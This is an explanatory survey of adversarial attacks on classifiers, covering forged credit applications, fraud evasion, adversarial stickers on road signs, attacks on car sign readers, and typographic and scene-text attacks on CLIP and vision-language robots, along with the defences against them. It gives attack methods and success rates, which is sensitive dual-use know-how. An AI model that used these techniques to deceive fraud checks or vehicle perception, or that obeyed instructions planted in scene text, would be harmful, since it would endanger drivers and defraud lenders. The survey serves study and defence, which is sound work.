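Here r lists the changes, L is the cross-entropy penalty for the desired class t, and v ⊙ r multiplies each change by the importance of its field. A large lie about pets can therefore count for less than a small one about income. The attack fooled a neural network about 95% of the time on three of four credit datasets, and 86% of the time on the fourth. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in ordinary ℓ2 distance, but smaller once weighted by importance. The weights came from each field's correlation with the outcome, so the experiments don't show whether a loan officer would notice the changes.

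Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues adapted three existing attacks to 1,000 German credit applications in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021). Their classifier refused anyone with a risk score above 0.192. The unmodified attacks never succeeded, because they assumed a threshold of 0.5 and stopped too early. With the right threshold, all three succeeded every time, but up to 87% of the values they produced were impossible, such as a yes-or-no field set to something other than 0 or 1. Cartella and colleagues then corrected such values during the attack and barred changes to four fields, including age and credit history, and the attacks still always succeeded. In one case, changing only the applicant's checking account status lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

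Cartella and colleagues also sent 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud detection system in commercial use, whose details they kept secret. They had prepared the transactions on a substitute model, assuming that an attacker could get the training data. The system gave 35 of the altered transactions a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six without a human check.

Some fields in real records also depend on others. In data from the American lender Lending Club, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000 without changing the instalment, the fields no longer match, and a simple check can reject the record.

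Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much it matters when the attack applies such rules. They attacked neural networks with a limit of 0.1 standard deviations on each change to a numerical field, and counted the valid records whose predicted class changed, averaged over three runs:

| Data | Rules applied only after the attack | Rules applied at every step | Rules at every step, and only fields the attacker controls |
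|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Discarding the invalid records afterwards would make the loan model look almost perfectly safe. The third restriction had opposite effects on the first two datasets. On the loan data, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the restriction, but with it every altered record was valid. Changing only the fields that borrowers fill in themselves was enough to mislead the classifier. On the payment data, Zeng and colleagues found that the classifier relied mostly on fields that a fraudster can't change.

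These counts include every change of class, so some may be good borrowers whom the attack turned into predicted defaulters, a change no applicant would want. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) aimed their main attacks at a desired class, "fully paid". They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and changed only fields such as income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan. The attacks did moderate damage. A logistic regression's probability of ranking a random repayer above a random defaulter fell from 90% to 86%, and it predicted about 7% fewer defaults.

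Niewzwaag and colleagues also retrained the models with attacked records added to the training data. A retrained neural network ranked attacked applications correctly 95–96% of the time, compared with 90% for honest applications under ordinary training. One possible explanation for why forged applications were, oddly, easier to judge than honest ones is that the attack changes defaulters' records in a characteristic direction, and the network learned to recognise this pattern. An applicant who types in a higher income might not produce the same pattern. The protection also carried over poorly to a test that set random fields to extreme values.

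## How do sticker attacks make a camera system report a chosen class?

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can't set the classifier's input values directly, as someone forging a loan application can. A camera turns the sign into pixel values, which vary with distance, angle and light. The same sticker therefore produces many altered inputs x′, one for each view, and the attacker needs as many of them as possible to fall in the desired class.

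### One sticker for any scene

The usual targeted attack on a digital image looks for the x′ within a budget ε that gives the desired class t the highest probability. The toaster sticker from the start of the report solves a different problem. Brown and colleagues limited the patch's area instead of the size of the change, and replaced the single image with an average over many:

maximise, over all patches p, the average of log P(t | A(p, x, l, s)).

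A(p, x, l, s) is the scene x with patch p at location l, after a change s in the patch's size and rotation. The average runs over many photographs, locations, sizes and rotations. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 2% in one scene counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100% in another, so improving the scenes where the patch does worst can raise the average a lot.

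This objective has no term for the distance from the original photograph. If a patch covers a tenth of a 299 × 299 pixel colour photograph and changes the values there by a root mean square of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance is about 82. The average is less than 1 for Carlini and Wagner's digital attacks targeting random ImageNet classes.

The photograph with the sticker is very unlikely to be an ordinary counterfactual, because a far smaller change would turn "banana" into some other class, such as "notebook". It is also very unlikely to be the nearest photograph classified as "toaster", because the patch has to work in scenes the attacker has never seen, and a weaker patch would be enough for this one. It is still an adversarial example if the limit on the patch's area replaces ε, because people would still call it a picture of a banana. Since "toaster" is a wrong class, the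 sticker also succeeds as an untargeted attack.

Brown and colleagues think the attack works because ImageNet classifiers must give one label to a photograph that may show several things. In their view, training therefore teaches classifiers to pick out the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to them than any real object. In tests on 400 photographs for each patch size, with patches placed at random, the patch made classifiers report a toaster far more often than a picture of a real toaster did. The researchers expected a system that labels each object separately to report a toaster where the patch was and still report the banana.

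A patch that works everywhere has to be fairly large. Brown and colleagues contrast it with an earlier untargeted attack that fooled classifiers on most small photographs by changing a single pixel, about 0.1% of the image. When they tried the printed sticker on a phone app whose classifier they had not used to make it, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture. They also made disguised versions that resemble a tie-dye pattern. This brings a distance back into the problem, measured from the pattern rather than from the scene.

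### Averaging over views

The averaging method comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who call it Expectation over Transformation. They alter one object and average over the ways in which a camera might see it:

maximise the average over views s of log P(t | s(x′)), subject to the average of d(s(x′), s(x)) being below ε.

This version keeps the distance, but measures it between the images the camera would record of the altered and original objects. For a solid object, x is the surface colouring and s turns it into a picture from some angle.

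Averaging over views requires a larger change, as the line with classes A, B and C illustrates. A is the correct class, B starts at u = 1 and C, the desired class, starts at u = 3. Suppose a camera records the whole change from close up, three quarters of it from farther away and half of it from the end of the road. A change of 3.2, which is enough for C in the digital file, is recorded as 3.2, 2.4 and 1.6, so the classifier outputs C once and B twice. To produce C in all three views, the change has to exceed 6, which is twice the distance to the nearest point of C. To produce some wrong class in all three, it only has to exceed 2.

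Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each towards a randomly chosen desired class, and tested every altered image under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. The classifier output the desired class 96.4% of the time on average. They also altered the surfaces of ten 3D models, each towards 20 random desired classes. When these 200 versions were viewed from random angles, the classifier output the desired class 83.4% of the time on average, and the rate varied much more between versions than it had between photographs.

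They then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

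The method gives no guarantee for views outside the range it averaged over. It can also fail if the limit on the change is too tight or the range of views is too wide. As an extreme example, no object could be adversarial if a "view" replaced every pixel with a random value.

### A stop sign read as a speed limit

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) starts from the ordinary targeted search and adds three constraints that a real sign imposes.

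- The change must stay on the sign, because an attacker can't control the background. A mask M, which is 1 where the attacker may change the surface and 0 elsewhere, enforces this. It can also confine the change to patches that look like ordinary graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore.
- A printer must be able to produce the colours. The method takes each colour in the sticker, multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, and adds up the results. If the printable shades of grey are 0, 0.5 and 1, a shade of 0.5 scores 0, and a shade of 0.25 scores 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.05.
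- The change must work from many distances and angles and in different light. The method averages over real photographs of the sign as well as artificially altered ones, since artificial changes can miss physical effects.

The search then minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + (printability score) + (average over views of the penalty for not getting t),

where δ is the change to the sign. The mask does for the sticker what the set of allowed actions A(x) does for a loan applicant. The distance term is still there, but now it only restrains changes that already fit the constraints.

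The stickers were tested on two road-sign classifiers built for the study. One recognised the 17 most common signs in an American dataset, with 91% accuracy. The other used a German dataset with American stop signs added, and had 95.7% accuracy. The laboratory test used photographs of each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (0° to 60°). A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the desired class and had correctly read a clean sign from the same position. The drive-by test used video filmed from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, with every tenth frame classified.

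| Change | Classifier | Desired class | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a whole stop sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 67% | Not tested |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | German | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
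| Poster that alters only the arrow of a right-turn sign | American | Stop | 73% | Not tested |

These rates are high for a specific wrong class, but with only 15 photographs per sign, a single photograph changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. Some successes were also narrow. In one laboratory photograph of the black and white stickers, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The attackers also knew everything about the classifiers and cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classification.

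### The objection from moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (July 2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a sign from a changing distance, so an attack that works at one distance will fail at most others. They altered pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. With one of the attacks, 32% of the pictures that had fooled a detector as digital files failed to fool it from 0.5 m, and 86% failed from 1.5 m. Since the detector would still recognize the stop sign in most frames, they expected a car to make the right decision most of the time.

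This is good evidence about those three attacks, none of which had averaged over distances. It is less precise than it looks, because the detector found only 28% of the unaltered printed signs at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial in most viewing conditions. Athalye and colleagues did so for a classifier in a paper from the same month.

Their next objection, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), was that fooling a classifier on close-ups of road signs doesn't show that a car is in danger, because no car receives such neat close-ups. A classifier labels a whole picture, while a detector finds the objects in it, draws a box around each and labels the boxes. When Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos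 of Eykholt and colleagues' altered stop signs, both found these signs about as well as real ones.

They gave several reasons why cropping by hand makes an attack easier. It removes most of the effect of distance and slant. It also shrinks the sign to 32 × 32 pixels, so the attacker needs to change fewer pixels. Finally, a detector's boxes are inaccurate, so without hand cropping the sticker would appear in a different place in the box each time. Eykholt and colleagues tested this last point by cropping at random while keeping most of the sign in the picture. The share of photographs given the desired class fell from 100% to 70% on the American classifier and from 80% to 60% on the German one. The share given any wrong class was still 90% on the American classifier and 100% on the German one.

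However, nobody had optimised those stickers to fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, so the test showed that the attack didn't carry over, not that detectors were safe. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no evidence of a successful attack existed yet. Two months later, three of them fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), including with physical objects, although it took large changes.

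In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) altered printed stop signs so that Faster R-CNN would report a chosen class, "person" or "sports ball". This detector proposes many overlapping regions for one object and classifies each, so the attack averages the penalty over all the regions, as well as over random views and backgrounds. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the word "STOP" intact so that people could still read it. In indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet at angles of up to 60°, the detector's highest-scoring class was "person" 87% of the time. They had full access to the detector and left open whether the attack would work without it.

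### A chosen class, any wrong class, or nothing

These experiments also show how much harder it is to get a particular wrong class from a real object than to get any wrong class. Each row below lists the attack's target class, and the last column covers photographs classified as the target or as any other wrong class.

| Object | Desired class | Got the desired class | Got any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
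| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 98% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 90% |
| Coffee mug | Cash machine | 71% | 100% |
| Right-turn sign | Stop | 73% | 100% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like stickers | Speed limit 45 | 67% | 73% |
| Stop sign, random crop, American classifier | Speed limit 45 | 70% | 90% |
| Stop sign, random crop, German classifier | Speed limit 80 | 60% | 100% |

When the turtle wasn't classified as a "rifle", it was most often classified as a "revolver", then a "holster" or an "assault rifle", which suggests that the change had moved it towards the target class but not quite far enough. The right-turn sign's misses were closer to the original class. Three of the four were "added lane", another warning sign, and Eykholt and colleagues suspect that warning signs look so alike that a small change is enough to make the classifier confuse them.

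The choice of class also matters more for a physical object than for a digital image. Chen and colleagues picked "person" and "sports ball" because these are fairly similar to a stop sign in size and shape. They warn that some classes could require changes so large that the sign would no longer look like a stop sign. Other classes fail at a distance, where the sign appears small, because the detector could recognise a small kite but not a small truck. An attacker who doesn't care which error occurs can try several classes and keep the easiest.

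A detector can also report no object at all. It reports an object only when some class's score passes a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at 30%. To hide a stop sign, the sticker must keep every class's score in that part of the picture below the threshold. To make the detector report a person instead, the sticker must raise the "person" score above both the threshold and the "stop sign" score. Hiding an object is therefore like targeting an extra class called "nothing", which was the aim of Lu and colleagues' attacks on YOLO in July 2017.

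Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish four goals: hiding a sign, making a sign appear, making the system misread a sign as any other sign, and making it misread a sign as a chosen one. They consider the chosen misreading more destructive than the arbitrary one. Making a sign appear also involves a chosen class, but the starting object need not be a sign. In *Rogue Signs* (2018), the attackers altered advertisements and harmless signs, and a classifier identified them as the desired traffic sign more than 95% of the time.

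### Tests on commercial cars

Evidence from cars on sale is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial sign reader in real driving. Jia and colleagues made a 2021-model car miss a sign and misread a sign as an arbitrary wrong one, but did not report trying to make it report a chosen class.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues' method, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two public detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector three times each.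 Two combinations worked every time, both on the same car's stop-sign reader, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were tested on detectors they weren't designed on.

Wang and colleagues trace part of this gap to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. A car that remembers signs in this way makes hiding difficult, because the sticker must work at every moment when the car might notice the sign. It makes a false sign easier, because one success is enough. If the sticker succeeds with probability f_i at moment i, the chances are

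- hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m
- making a sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

If a sticker has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and making a false sign appear succeeds 97% of the time. The formulas treat the moments as independent. A sticker that fails at one moment probably fails at the next for the same reason, so the real difference between the two rates is likely to be smaller. When Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to measurements of one published method on six unfamiliar detectors, they got 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for making one appear.

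Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of the four cars showed no sign of it and all six attacks on that car also failed. Stickers designed on one network often don't work on another.

If an attacker wants a car to misread an existing sign in a chosen way, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, the car's memory of earlier readings could help or hinder the attack. Wang and colleagues left this case to future work, but they point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. Suppose that in each of five seconds a car reads an altered stop sign as "speed limit 45" with probability 60%, as nothing with 30% and as "stop" with 10%. The attack succeeds 99% of the time if a single "45" reading is enough, about 86% if the car keeps its first or its last sign reading, and only 59% if a single "stop" reading defeats it.

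Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the strongest result for making commercial cars display a chosen class, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their patterns look like street art or advertising to people, but sign-recognition systems classify them as a particular sign. They drove cars from two leading brands past the patterns ten times in each set-up, with the pattern ahead of the car or off to the side. The cars displayed the chosen sign, a 5 km/h limit or "children crossing", in 97% of runs. This fits Wang and colleagues' claim that making a sign appear is much easier than hiding one.

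Anyone can fool a sign reader with a realistic speed limit sign, so the result counts as an attack only if people don't see a sign there. Ma and colleagues tested this with 121 participants. Of those who saw a genuine stop sign, 90% said the picture contained a real one, compared with 21% for the adversarial version. This in effect tests Freiesleben's condition that an adversarial example must be misclassified, with ordinary people supplying the true label. In another test, leaving the word "STOP" out of the pattern cut human recognition to 19%, while a detector still reported a stop sign 82% of the time.

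A false sign on a car's dashboard display doesn't always change how the car drives. Ma and colleagues checked only the display in real cars, but in a simulator a vehicle stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs. The simulated vehicle never stopped for patterns from earlier attacks, partly because the detector recognised them only at short range. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carry the patches, and with some of them the detector frequently reported stop signs but the vehicle didn't stop.

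### Stickers that name the class in words

Some newer vision systems have no fixed set of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from a vast number of captioned images. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with the name of each class the user suggests and picks the best match. This lets an attacker specify the desired class by writing its name on the object. In a demonstration from OpenAI, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

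Such typographic attacks need no access to the model and no search. The written words replace the objective used to optimise the toaster patch, and the attacker doesn't need to average over views as long as the writing stays legible. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes CLIP's vulnerability to these attacks to its reliance on text in training, and reports that other teams have since used written words to cause chosen misclassifications in object detectors also. The paper's defence finds the parts of the network that respond to writing and suppresses them when the model runs, without retraining it.

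That defence might suit a system that recognises fruit, but it would be awkward for one that reads road signs, where only the writing distinguishes a limit of 35 from a limit of 45. *QuISE* (2026) instead edits the parts of an image that are irrelevant to the user's question.

Text in a scene can also mislead models that answer questions and control machines. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which text that fit naturally into a scene misled such models under real-world conditions, and other work in which it changed what a robot did. These attacks can still fail when the text is too small. When *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested four models with harmful instructions rather than class names, lettering 6 pixels high almost never worked. A word sticker on a distant sign would have the same problem.

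Whether these cases are adversarial examples depends on what the system is asked to do. "iPod" is the wrong answer if it is asked to identify an apple with that word on its label, but a caption could reasonably mention the word.

### What patch defences guarantee

Brown and colleagues point out that a defence against small changes to every pixel offers little protection against a large change to a few. Randomly transforming the picture before classifying it does not help either, because an attacker can design the sticker to work on average across those transformations.

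*PatchCleanser* (2021) offers a proof instead, for any image classifier. It uses a set of masks that blank out part of the picture. Wherever a patch of up to a set size lies, at least one mask covers it completely. The defence then works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the picture once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the minority answer never changes, the defence outputs it. If no minority answer passes this test, it outputs the majority answer.

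The guarantee covers every picture that the classifier would label correctly under any two masks if there were no patch. In the first round, one mask hides the patch and leaves only genuine parts of the picture visible, so at least one answer is correct. A wrong minority answer fails in the second round, when the added mask hides the patch. If the majority is wrong, the correct answer is in the minority and passes the second round.

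The proof rules out every wrong class, including the one the attacker wants, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. But it covers only patches up to the set size and, in this form, only one patch at a time. It doesn't apply to a poster that covers a whole stop sign, because none of the real sign is left visible to classify. It is also about classifiers, whereas a car needs a detector.

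Other defences have been tested but come without a proof. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used Eykholt and colleagues' method to attack a real "speed limit 35" sign with two printed bars that covered about 19% of it. Four ordinary networks, each tested on photographs from four distances, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. With the defence, the same networks read it correctly in 12 of 16. The bars had been designed using other models, and the paper leaves attacks adapted to the defence for future work.

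Wang and colleagues observe that, in a car that remembers signs, attacks that make the system report a false sign are harder to defend against than attacks that hide a real one. A defence against hiding only has to let the car detect the sign once on the approach, while a defence against a false sign has to work at every moment.
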